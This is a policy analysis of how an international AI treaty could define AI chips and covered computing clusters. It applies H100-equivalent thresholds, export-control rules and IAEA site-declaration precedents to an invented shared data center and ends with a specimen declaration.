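Speed in 16-bit arithmetic matters most for training, and the H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, has only 15% of the H100's. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368 and its performance density is 2.9, just below the American thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and can read it faster.

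Memory bandwidth affects how fast a model answers questions, because a language model writes one word fragment at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read all of it about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 could therefore produce text faster for a single user, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its TPP. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the weights for all of them.

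The US government came to the same view of the H20 in April 2025, when it told NVIDIA that exports to China of the H20, or of any chip with matching memory or interconnect bandwidth, would need a license. Under a later rule (Federal Register, 2026), the government will consider license applications for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies. It has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, at 141 gigabytes, so a declaration in H100-equivalents would not distinguish the two.

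That rule also requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the specifications before export, which it may do by testing a sample it picks from the batch. An inspectorate could check datasheets the same way, using a few chips from a declared hall, though owners might object to inspectors removing chips that are earning revenue.

How chips compare also depends on the number format. Weather models and other scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and the MI250X is more than 40% faster than the H100 in that format. By TPP, it counts as only 0.39 of an H100. TPP is the right measure for a treaty about AI, so a state can't simply copy the published speed of a scientific supercomputer into its declaration.

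### A draft treaty that counts capacity

The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", whether for training models or running them. The term may also include hardware that was built for something else but that an owner can effectively repurpose. The draft leaves the precise wording to an annex.

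According to the proposal's notes, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so the proposal counts capacity in H100-equivalents. A state must declare a cluster and accept monitoring if its chips could train or run AI and together exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The November 2026 US rule also sets a threshold for total capacity, but a much higher one. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 758 H100s.

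Counting total computing power covers large groups of slower chips that a per-chip threshold would miss. An RTX A6000 is too slow to fall under the American definition, but 600 of them amount to 94 H100-equivalents. To prevent illicit training across many small groups of chips, the draft also sets a separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s exceed this limit, although they have only about as much computing power as two H100s.

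The draft's wording doesn't quite match its notes. The article on definitions describes a covered cluster as a set of *AI chips*, so a government could argue that graphics cards are not AI chips and that their capacity is irrelevant. The annex would have to rule out that argument, perhaps by defining an AI chip as any chip above a low level of performance.

Scher and colleagues also suggest that, for now, inspectors could recognize AI chips by their specialized matrix units and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside the processor. This works for the H100 and the H20, but less well for the RTX 6000 Ada, which uses ordinary graphics memory.

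### Hard cases

A weather service's H100s count as AI compute under the design and capability tests. Only a use test would exclude them, and even that is becoming doubtful because some weather forecasting now uses AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting model alongside its traditional simulation since February 2025.

Some scientific machines have no accelerators. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, for example, runs on about 159,000 fast but otherwise ordinary processors. Together they can do 2.15 quintillion 16-bit operations a second, about as many as 2,200 H100s. In 2024, Japanese researchers announced a language model with 13 billion parameters that they had trained on part of the machine. The draft agreement names "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so it would cover Fugaku.

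Film studios use graphics cards for rendering, which means calculating how light would fall on a scene. The same cards can train an AI model overnight, even if the studio truthfully says that it uses them to make films. Many rendering programs also use a small neural network to remove grain from the picture, so a strict use test would cover a studio that runs one of these programs because of a minor feature of its software.

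An RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of an H100's. An internet café with 60 of them would have about 20 H100-equivalents, more than the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose their limit so that ordinary people would not cross it by accident. Very few individuals own the 48 cards needed to exceed it, but small businesses might. Exempting gaming cards would help the café, but it would also let someone fill an unmonitored warehouse with them.

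**Processors with matrix units.** Many ordinary server processors now contain circuits for AI. Intel's Xeon processors have a matrix accelerator in each core, and Cisco's *AI Performance* promotes it as a way to run AI models without buying separate accelerators. A 56-core Xeon running at 2 GHz has a TPP of about 1,835. That is only 0.12 of an H100, but data centers contain many Xeons. About 140 of them, in 70 ordinary servers, would reach the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

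A treaty that counted all server processors like this Xeon would cover much of the world's business computing. Setting a minimum performance density could avoid this. The Xeon spreads its performance over roughly 1,600 square millimeters of silicon, so its density is about 1.1. A minimum of 1.6, the lowest figure in the American rule, would exclude it and still include the H20. The gap is closing, however, since Intel also sells server processors with 128 cores. The minimum would also exclude Fugaku's processors, so the treaty would still have to name supercomputers separately.

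Some companies sell inference-only chips, which are meant for running finished models rather than training new ones. Groq's first chip has a TPP of 6,000, well above the H20's, but only 0.23 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 70-gigabyte model would take more than 300 of them. The draft agreement counts such chips as AI chips, which makes sense because they can help train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Inference chips can generate the attempts while other chips update the model.

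A chip that could never be used to train a model would be useful to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development should start early. Until someone shows that a chip can't be adapted for training, a state should declare it with its other AI chips, perhaps in a separate column.

**Spare and broken chips.** A use test would miss spare chips in a storeroom, as it would crated ones. Broken chips are harder to handle because an owner could report a working accelerator as dead and move it elsewhere, and an inspector can't tell by looking whether a chip works. Scher and colleagues would treat broken, surplus and retired chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and would normally forbid owners to salvage or resell the parts. This rule is strict, but chips fail regularly in large clusters, so a looser one would give every owner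 a steady supply of uncounted chips.

### How China's statistics divide computing power

In its official statistics, China already divides computing power into three classes: *general* computing from servers with ordinary processors, *intelligent* computing from servers with accelerators, and *supercomputing* from large scientific machines. In October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) in total by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%.

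The division between general and intelligent computing is close to a design test, and its use shows that a government can collect such figures from many data centers. But supercomputing is a class of machine rather than a class of chip. If the hypothetical weather service were in China, its 512 H100s could count as supercomputing, while identical chips in the cloud company's cages counted as intelligent computing. A Chinese declaration that reported only intelligent computing might therefore leave out scientific machines with many accelerators.

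The number format also matters. The target for intelligent computing works out to 105 exaflops, which would take about 106,000 H100s if the figure referred to 16-bit operations, but nearly 1.6 million if it referred to standard 32-bit ones. National totals can be usefully compared with a declaration only if statisticians state the number format and count every country's chips the same way.

### The invented building, chip by chip

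The tests give different results for the eight-tenant building once its hardware is described in more detail. Suppose the film studio's 600 cards are RTX 6000 Adas and all the H100s are the SXM version. The bank has 1,000 servers with two 56-core Xeons each, and the storage firm's older processors have no matrix units. The hospital uses AI to read scans, and the two small firms are developing chatbots.

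| Tenant | Hardware | Sold mainly for AI? | TPP of 4,800 or more per chip? | Doing AI work? | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2,000 Xeons | No | No | No | 232 |
| Storage firm | Older processors, disks | No | No | No | Close to 0 |
| Hospital | 8 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Two small firms | 16 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Weather service | 512 H100s | Yes | Yes | Not today | 512 |
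| Film studio | 600 RTX 6000 Adas | No | Yes | Only to remove grain | 221 |
| Cloud company | 4,096 H100s | Yes | Yes | Varies by the hour | 4,096 |

Under the design test, the building has 4,632 H100s to declare. A capability test with the American threshold of 4,800 adds the film studio's cards and raises the total to 4,853 H100-equivalents. Counting the bank's processors too would raise it to 5,085. The three totals are within 10% of each other because the cloud company's chips make up most of each.

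Under the use test, the total changes with what the cloud company's customers are doing. Leaving aside the film studio's grain removal, it is 24 H100s if they are all doing other work and 4,120 if they are all using AI, so a state could truthfully report either figure depending on the hour.

Capability is therefore the best basis for deciding what to declare. A list giving the TPP and memory of common chip models would keep the work simple, since most owners could look up their chips and multiply by the number they own. Use can still affect how chips are inspected after they are declared. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors vary their methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work, so the film studio might declare its 600 cards and then receive far less attention than the cloud company.

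The hospital and the two small firms each have eight H100s, half of the draft agreement's limit. Whether they have to declare anything depends on whether their three servers count separately or as one group of 24 chips.

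## When chips in one building count as one cluster

A single accelerator can't train a large model in any useful time, so agreements set their main thresholds for groups of chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. One H100 would take roughly 32 years to perform that many operations, while 2,000 could do it in six days. A group threshold keeps a treaty focused on owners who could break its rules and leaves out people with a few chips, but it requires a rule for deciding which chips belong together.

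### What can join chips into a group

A rule can group chips by where they are, how fast their connections are, who controls them, or whether they are working on the same job.

Location is the easiest criterion to check because inspectors can see which building a server is in, but servers in the same building may have nothing else in common.

Connection speed matters because chips that train a model together have to combine their changes to the model's weights after each step, and those changes can take up as much space as the model itself. For a 70-gigabyte model, sending one full set of changes takes about 6 seconds at 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), 22 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, and more than nine minutes at 1 Gbit/s, the speed of a fast home connection. Chips with slow connections would spend most of their time waiting. But researchers are finding ways to send less data, and *How to Catch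 a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts this low-bandwidth training among the trends that make a fixed threshold harder to maintain.

Control matters because a company with chips in ten cities can decide at any time to use them together, whereas companies that share a building would first have to agree. But ownership records don't always show who controls the chips. Grouping chips by job has the same drawback as a use test, because an owner can start or split a job within minutes.

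### The covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues use three of these tests and leave out control. Their unit, the covered chip cluster, is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if any one of the following is true:

- They are physically co-located.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
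- They are networked to perform workloads together.

The draft's examples include a single rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and three servers in the same building with eight H100 chips each.

The wording covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, this includes chips that aren't connected, so two servers in Paris and one in Lima would count together toward the limit. Scher and colleagues can't have meant this, because elsewhere they let owners keep smaller holdings outside monitored facilities, but a treaty's final text would have to rule it out.

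They chose 16 H100s mainly to support the draft's limits on training. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve 50% of their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Dividing each training limit by this speed gives the time an undeclared group of 16 would need to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues give the 8-bit times for the first and last limits, and the same calculation gives the other times.

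| Operations | What the draft requires above this | Time at 8 bits | Time at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Report the run and get approval | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10²³ | No further training of models that predate the agreement | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁴ | No training of new models | 2 years | 4 years |

An owner of 16 undeclared H100s could therefore pass the reporting limit in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training on that scale probably poses little risk. Training a new model to the prohibited level would take two years, which they consider somewhat impractical. The middle row is more troubling because anyone can download a capable model that predates the agreement, and 16 H100s could give it a prohibited amount of extra training in ten weeks.

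The other reasons for the limit are practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centers. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because small groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues still think the limit might have to fall to eight. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

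Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 would have to fall to about five after the first year and below two after the second. This is one reason they also want to restrict research.

Newer chips also put more capacity in each server. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200s, a successor to the H100, has about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so it exceeds both limits by itself. If the hospital in the invented building replaced its eight H100s with eight B200s, it would have a covered cluster of its own.

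### Three servers with three owners

For now, the hospital and the two small firms are unrelated tenants with one eight-H100 server each, and no cable connects the servers. But their 24 chips together match the draft's example exactly, so they count as a covered cluster.

Any two of these tenants would have 16 H100s between them, and the threshold is more than 16, so in an otherwise empty building both would be exempt until the third moved in. But the hypothetical building also houses the cloud company's 4,096 H100s, so under the location test even one accelerator there would be part of a covered cluster. If the hospital had kept the same server in its own basement, it would not have had to declare it.

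If a hospital's server counted as part of a cluster, its government would have to put the server on a register giving its location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and connections, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving the chips would normally require 14 days' notice and approval from the technical body. Moving the server to another building might not be a simple solution, because the draft forbids governments to split up chips to evade the rule.

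There is still a case for being this strict, because an operator can connect two tenants' servers with a single cable, and a government can easily invent tenants. It could register the cloud company's 512 servers in the names of 512 different companies, each owning eight H100s. If inspectors counted by owner, none of these companies would have to declare anything, but inspectors who counted by location would still find 4,096 H100s.

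### Repairing the definition

One fix is to require *common control*. Baker and colleagues count chips as a cluster only if a single entity controls them, though the chips may be in many places. This would exempt the hospital and the two firms. It would also cover a company with 16 H100s in each of 250 buildings, which has 4,000 in total but doesn't exceed the draft's limit in any one building. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) similarly focuses on the legal entities that own and operate data centers rather than on the buildings.

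The obvious way to evade a rule based on control is to use front companies. The rule would have to combine the holdings of companies with the same parent or hidden backer, and inspectors might struggle to prove the connection. A developer could also rent the servers of the hospital and both firms and train a model on all 24 chips, although no owner has more than eight. The rule would therefore have to add up what one customer rents from different owners. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. That would help with large providers but less with a hospital renting out one server.

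Another fix is to count chips in the same building together only if a fast *network link* joins them. This too would exempt the hospital and the two firms, and it would catch the 512 front companies once they connected their servers for a training run. But an owner could wait to connect its servers until the inspectors had left.

Whether chips count as one cluster also depends on how the rule defines a link. Suppose the film studio keeps its 600 graphics cards in 150 machines, each with a 10 Gbit/s connection. The draft adds up the connections between machines, so the studio's cards count as one cluster. A rule that required each connection to exceed 25 Gbit/s would exclude all 600. Tenants may also reach the internet through the same switch, a device that passes data between cables. If sharing a switch counted as a link, the hospital would again be in a cluster with its neighbors. A sensible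 rule would count private connections between tenants and ignore shared internet service.

Another option is to make the operator report totals for small tenants, who would declare nothing themselves. The operator would report how many of these tenants there are and how many accelerators they have in total. In the hypothetical building, the entry would be 24 H100s belonging to three tenants, which should not cause concern. An entry of 4,096 H100s belonging to 512 tenants with eight each would prompt an inspection.

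Heim and colleagues propose a similar reporting role for companies that provide computing power, and compare it to how airlines and banks keep customer records for governments. A colocation operator usually owns none of the machines, so the duty would work only if its tenants had to tell it what they install.

These fixes work better together than separately. Who has to declare should depend on who controls the chips, because that exempts small unrelated tenants without letting a large owner avoid declaring by scattering its chips. The operator's total would reveal suspicious numbers of small tenants, and a private link between tenants would be a reason to count their chips as one group.

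### The American definition of 2023

The United States briefly had its own cluster definition, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required any company, person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

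A cluster's machines had to be in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 Gbit/s, and theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The connection could be indirect. If one machine had a fast link to a second and the second had one to a third, all three counted together.

The order counted chips as one cluster only if they were co-located and joined by a fast network. Under the draft agreement, co-location alone is enough. The order would not have covered the hospital and its neighbors at any threshold, but it could also have missed large amounts of computing power split between sites. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring data centers would have had a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, yet neither site would have reached the threshold.

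The order also didn't specify a number format, or whether to count the speedup that chipmakers advertise for skipping zeros. The number of H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on both.

| How operations are counted | One H100, trillion operations per second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | About 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 3,958 | About 25,300 |

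Two companies with identical clusters could therefore have interpreted the order differently, and only one might have reported. If all 40 megawatts in the hypothetical building went to H100s, it could hold about 28,600 of them, which would reach the threshold only under the most generous counting method.

The order directed the Commerce Department to write its own definition, and in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, from another firm, Steptoe, quotes the new definition, which excluded the speedup from skipping zeros and no longer mentioned a single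 data center. Removing that condition would have closed the gap for neighboring sites joined by a fast enough network. The definition still didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could mean either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s. The department never finalized the rule.

A later American order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025), measures size by electricity. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power dedicated to AI, enough for about 71,000 H100s. Power is a reasonable measure for an order meant to speed up building permits, but in a shared building, someone would first have to work out how much of the power is for AI.

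### Higher thresholds and falling tiers

Other proposals set their thresholds between the draft agreement's 16 H100s and the American order's tens of thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four gave a numerical threshold. Besides the draft agreement, two of those four set thresholds for computing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set both limits ten times higher, at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. At 16-bit precision, the two licensing thresholds equal about 101 and 1,011 H100s. Aguirre's limit for a ban is about the level at which the American order would have required a report.

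Lower thresholds bring in many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Not all of them contain accelerators, but inspectors would have to find out which do. Sixteen H100s use only about 22 kilowatts, so at the draft's limit the search would extend to server rooms in offices and universities.

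Baker and colleagues avoid much of this burden by considering only clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, and they suggest that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands might be practical. They give no exact figure because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time. That is scientifically fair, but a treaty still has to set a number, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that a company with 1,900 chips knows whether it must declare them.

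Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. A threshold high enough to cover only a few clusters at first may cover dozens a few years later. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers do more with clusters below the threshold.

A treaty could instead start with a high threshold and lower it over time. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might declare and consolidate all data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. Inspectors could start with the sites that matter most while building the capacity to find the rest. Scher and colleagues compare this to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because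 they were hard to detect.

The disadvantage is that everyone below the current tier has time to prepare. A state with 9,000 accelerators in a shared building would have at least 40 days to move them before it had to declare them. Requiring a simple list of all clusters on the first day, and staging only the inspections and moves, would leave less time to hide chips.

### The invented building under each rule

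The comparison below applies each rule to the eight tenants. It excludes the bank's ordinary processors, as a minimum performance density would, so the total is 4,853 H100-equivalents. It also assumes that the weather service and the cloud company have fast internal networks and that no private cables join different tenants.

| Rule | Tenants it catches | Share of the building's capacity |
|---|---|---|
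| Draft agreement as written | 6: hospital, two small firms, weather service, film studio, cloud company | 100% |
| Draft's limit, under common control | 3: weather service, film studio, cloud company | 99.5% |
| Draft's limit, with each link above 25 Gbit/s | 2: weather service, cloud company | 95% |
| *A Narrow Path*, applied to each tenant | 3: weather service, film studio, cloud company | 99.5% |
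| *Keep the Future Human*, applied to each tenant | 1: cloud company | 84% |
| Thousands of chips, as in Baker and colleagues | 1: cloud company | 84% |
| Tiers of 100,000 and 10,000 | None | 0% |
| US order of 2023 | None | 0% |

Adding a control test to the draft's limit halves the number of tenants that must declare and leaves out only 0.5% of the capacity. An operator's report would cover those 24 omitted chips without requiring the hospital to declare them. Raising the limit to thousands of chips would exempt two more tenants, but it would leave out 757 H100-equivalents, including every accelerator that the weather service and the film studio own.

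The American order and the first two tiers do not cover the building. That may be acceptable for a rule aimed at the largest training runs, but a state could then spread a very large amount of computing across shared buildings of this size. Twenty-five such buildings would hold more than 121,000 H100-equivalents, and none would reach even the 10,000 tier.

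## Drawing the declared boundary inside a shared building

If common control determines who must declare, the tenants of the hypothetical building that must do so are the cloud company, the weather service and the film studio. The state still has to decide where their part of the building begins and ends. Inspectors need that boundary to know where the declared chips should be, and the other tenants need it so that the declaration doesn't describe their business too.

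Suppose the building has four halls. Hall 1 holds the cloud company's cage and, outside it, a few open racks of servers that belong to the hospital and the two small firms. In Hall 2, the weather service and the film studio each have a cage, and the cloud company has reserved a third, which is still empty. The bank fills Hall 3 and the storage firm fills Hall 4. The cloud company has also bought two spare servers, which it keeps in a storeroom by the loading dock. Together they contain 16 H100s, so the company now owns 4,112.

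### Four ways to draw the line

*Walls and cages* create a boundary that an inspector can see, and every server that enters or leaves has to pass through a door. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses barriers in a similar way. Under the standard safeguards agreement in IAEA (2026), it chooses its accounting areas partly so that barriers and cameras help it measure everything that goes in or out. But a cage doesn't stop cables, which run above the racks or under the floor.

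A boundary based on *electrical supply* includes everything that certain circuits feed. This suits power meters, which Baker and colleagues propose as one way to estimate how much work the chips have done. A meter helps only if it covers the declared chips and little else. In a shared building, a substation feeds the building, electrical rooms feed the halls, and distribution cabinets feed the rows of racks. The higher up this chain the state draws the boundary, the more of the building's other equipment it includes. Servers also commonly have two power supplies on separate circuits, so a declaration that lists only one circuit may miss half the electricity.

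A boundary based on *network connections* includes the chips that can exchange data quickly, along with anything else on the same private network. This boundary comes closest to what matters for training, but it is also the hardest to see, and an engineer can move it by plugging in a cable or changing a switch's settings.

A boundary based on *contracts* covers everything the tenant has a right to use, including storerooms and space it has reserved but not filled. Only this boundary includes the empty cage where the next thousand accelerators might go. However, leases are private, and the named tenant may be a front company.

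The weather service has its own cage, distribution cabinets, network and lease, and these four boundaries all contain the same 512 H100s. The cloud company's boundaries match less closely.

| Boundary for the cloud company | H100s inside | What else it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage in Hall 1 | 4,096 | Nothing | Spares, empty cage |
| Electrical supply to Hall 1 | 4,120 | Servers of the hospital and two small firms | Spares, empty cage |
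| Private network | 4,096 | Disks it rents from the storage firm in Hall 4 | Spares, empty cage |
| Lease | 4,112 | Empty cage | Rented disks |

The chip counts are within 1% of each other, but the boundaries include different neighbors. The electrical boundary would work much worse if it were drawn one level higher. If a single electrical room fed Halls 1 and 2, a boundary around its circuits would enclose both every installed H100 in the building and the film studio's cards.

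The cage is the best starting point for the boundary because people can see it and count what is inside. The boundary then extends to the storeroom and the empty cage covered by the lease. It is better to list the power and network connections that cross the boundary than to use them to define it.

### What crosses the line

A cage full of accelerators depends on equipment outside it. The declaration can describe each connection where it crosses the boundary and give its capacity, without describing the equipment outside.

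Cooling is the simplest case. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling supply limits how many accelerators a room can run. If the pipes to the cloud company's cage can carry away 7 megawatts of heat, the cage can run at most 5,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, which is a useful limit for inspectors to know. The declaration should leave out the capacity of the whole cooling plant, because a reader could subtract the cage's share and estimate what the neighbors use. For electricity, the declaration likewise needs only the circuits that enter the cage and the maximum power of each.

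Storage is harder to handle. Training needs a steady supply of data, and developers regularly save copies of the model during training. The cloud company keeps some of this material on its rented disks in Hall 4, connected by a 400 Gbit/s cable. The register that Scher and colleagues propose covers AI chips and their interconnects, so it would probably include the cable but not the disks. An entry could read "storage in the same building, 400 Gbit/s, no accelerators at the far end". It needn't name the storage firm, but someone has to confirm that there are no accelerators there.

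Management networks also cross the declared boundary. The operator monitors temperature, power and doors in every hall, and one entry for the whole building can cover that. The cloud company has a separate network that lets its engineers restart servers or reinstall their software from another city. For this network, the declaration should state where the engineers work and how many declared chips they can control. If the servers of two supposedly unrelated tenants were under the same remote control, that would be good evidence that the servers belonged to one cluster.

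Spare parts cross the declared boundary whenever a technician replaces a failed server. Some operators may keep parts for several tenants in one storeroom. A locked cabinet in that storeroom can then be a separate declared area, whose declaration lists the serial numbers of the chips inside.

### How nuclear safeguards define a site

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how much of the area around a declared facility counts as part of it. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's existing safeguards agreement. States that adopt it must provide a general description of every building on each nuclear site, with a map. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) has published a protocol for the Kingdom that includes the same requirement.

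A *site* includes the area the state marked out when it gave the IAEA design information about a facility, such as a reactor or a fuel plant. It also includes nearby installations that provide or use "essential services". The protocol names waste treatment and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material by remote control. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) add cooling towers, electrical substations, workshops, training centers and general stores. They also give computing services as an example of an essential service just outside the fence. Ordinary utilities count only if they are co-located with the facility.

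Under the guidelines, ownership should not affect whether a building belongs to the site. By contrast, what counts as a plant site in the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on operational control.

The IAEA wants a description of each building because the easiest place to hide nuclear work may be beside declared work, where guards, trained staff and equipment are already available. Someone hiding a row of accelerators would have the same reason to put it in a working data center. Inspectors can check even a brief description against what they see. If a building declared as a cafeteria has heavy electrical equipment on its roof, they can ask why.

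The descriptions are brief. The American form, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*, requires the number of floors, the area of each, the current use "in general terms" and any earlier nuclear use. The entries in the White House's *The List of Sites, Locations, Facilities, and Activities* (2009) are often a sentence or two long. The entry for a two-story building at Areva's fuel plant in Richland lists its uses as production support, "including computer operations", and taking apart fuel bundles. The bureau expected about 129 organizations to spend a total of 844 hours a year on the reporting rules, or roughly six and a half hours each.

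The guidelines single out universities and former nuclear research centers as difficult because most of their buildings may now be used for unrelated work. Only the buildings relevant to nuclear activities belong to the site. The state can describe other nearby buildings in an attachment, which the IAEA considers important for any building that once held nuclear material.

The guidelines illustrate this with a research center in a fictional country, Ruritania. Its declaration lists a research reactor and a small enrichment plant, but also the cafeteria and the visitor center. Three buildings inside the original boundary are not part of the site. They once housed studies of low-grade uranium ore, and the state later sold them to private companies that work on bioengineering and solid-state physics. An attachment explains the exclusion and notes that the companies regard their work as highly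 proprietary but are willing to meet the IAEA.

Two occupants share one declared building at the same center. One is a government agency that leases about a third of the floor space, which rises to half in the next annual update. The declaration lists the building's use and the agency's share, and includes a warning that inspectors may face restrictions in some areas. A shared data hall could be declared in much the same way.

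A site can also be smaller than a building. Some hospitals use depleted uranium to shield radiation equipment, and the guidelines allow the site to be just the rooms involved, though the preferred course is for the state to request an exemption. Under the standard safeguards agreement, however, a state that stores exempt material together with safeguarded material has to bring the exempt material back under safeguards. An AI agreement could likewise exempt the hospital's eight H100s until somebody moves them into the cloud company's cage.

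Copying the nuclear definition in full would include too much of a shared building. The disks in Hall 4 serve the accelerators, so the whole storage firm could count as an essential service and become part of the site. A sensible definition would include the cooling plant and the electrical rooms, because they belong to the operator and hold no customer's data, but would list only the cable to the storage firm.

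Safeguards also offer a way to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by dividing a facility into *material balance areas* and recording what enters and leaves each one. If a state asks, the IAEA may draw a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that inspectors can concentrate on measuring what goes in and out. The cloud company could ask for such an area around racks with an unusual network design. Inspectors could then count the servers, but they would not learn what the servers were computing.

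### What goes into the register

The 90-day chip register that Scher and colleagues propose is a good place to start. Each state would submit its first register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Inspectors could watch any planned move of chips, but in an emergency a state could move them first and report the move as soon as practicable.

The draft's rules don't say how precisely the register must give a chip's location. In a shared building, a street address covers the bank as well as the cloud company, so the register should also give the hall and the cage. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent, the 1991 START I treaty, which came with an agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons. A floor plan would serve the same purpose here.

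The draft also leaves open what counts as moving a chip. If a technician had to give the usual 14 days' notice and wait for approval to shift a server from one rack to the next, ordinary repairs would become very slow. A better rule could follow nuclear accounting, which records material entering and leaving each balance area. A state would give notice before a chip crossed the declared boundary, and report moves inside it in the next register. A spare server could then go from the storeroom to the cage on the day it was needed.

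The register should list interconnects inside the boundary separately from those that cross it. If each of the cloud company's servers has eight 400 Gbit/s ports for exchanging data with the others, each server's total of 3,200 Gbit/s is eight times the capacity of the single cable to the storage firm. A private cable to another tenant with accelerators would need its own entry, because it could join two clusters into one.

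### A specimen declaration

The example below covers the whole invented building. It assumes that the operator reports a total for tenants under the threshold, and it leaves out the bank's ordinary processors. The last column refers only to the five tenants that don't have to declare.

| Line | Entry | Does it reveal anything about an undeclared tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site code, address, coordinates, 24-hour contact | No |
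| 2 | Floor plan with declared areas marked and the rest blank | Yes, roughly how much space the others have |
| 3 | Cloud company, Hall 1: 4,096 H100 SXM in 512 servers | No |
| 4 | Cloud company, storeroom: 16 H100 SXM in 2 spare servers | No |
| 5 | Cloud company, Hall 2: one empty cage | No |
| 6 | Weather service, Hall 2: 512 H100 SXM in 64 servers | No |
| 7 | Film studio, Hall 2: 600 RTX 6000 Ada in 150 machines | No |
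| 8 | Annex with 5,224 serial numbers | No |
| 9 | Internal connections: 3,200 Gbit/s per H100 server, 10 Gbit/s per film studio machine | No |
| 10 | Circuits and cooling pipes entering each cage, with the limit of each | No |
| 11 | One distribution cabinet in Hall 1 also feeds racks outside the cage | Yes, that other equipment is there |
| 12 | Cable from Hall 1 to storage in the building: 400 Gbit/s, no accelerators at the far end | Yes, that a neighbor provides storage |
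| 13 | Internet links and place of remote control for each declared tenant | No |
| 14 | Tenants below the threshold: 3, with 24 H100s in total | Yes, their number and combined capacity |
| 15 | Halls 3 and 4: business computing and storage, no declarable chips | Yes, their general use |

None of the five revealing lines names a tenant, but line 12 nearly identifies one. The building has only one storage firm, so anyone who knows the tenants can work out that the cloud company is that firm's customer. The state could shorten the entry to "storage, no accelerators", but that would make the cable harder to trace.

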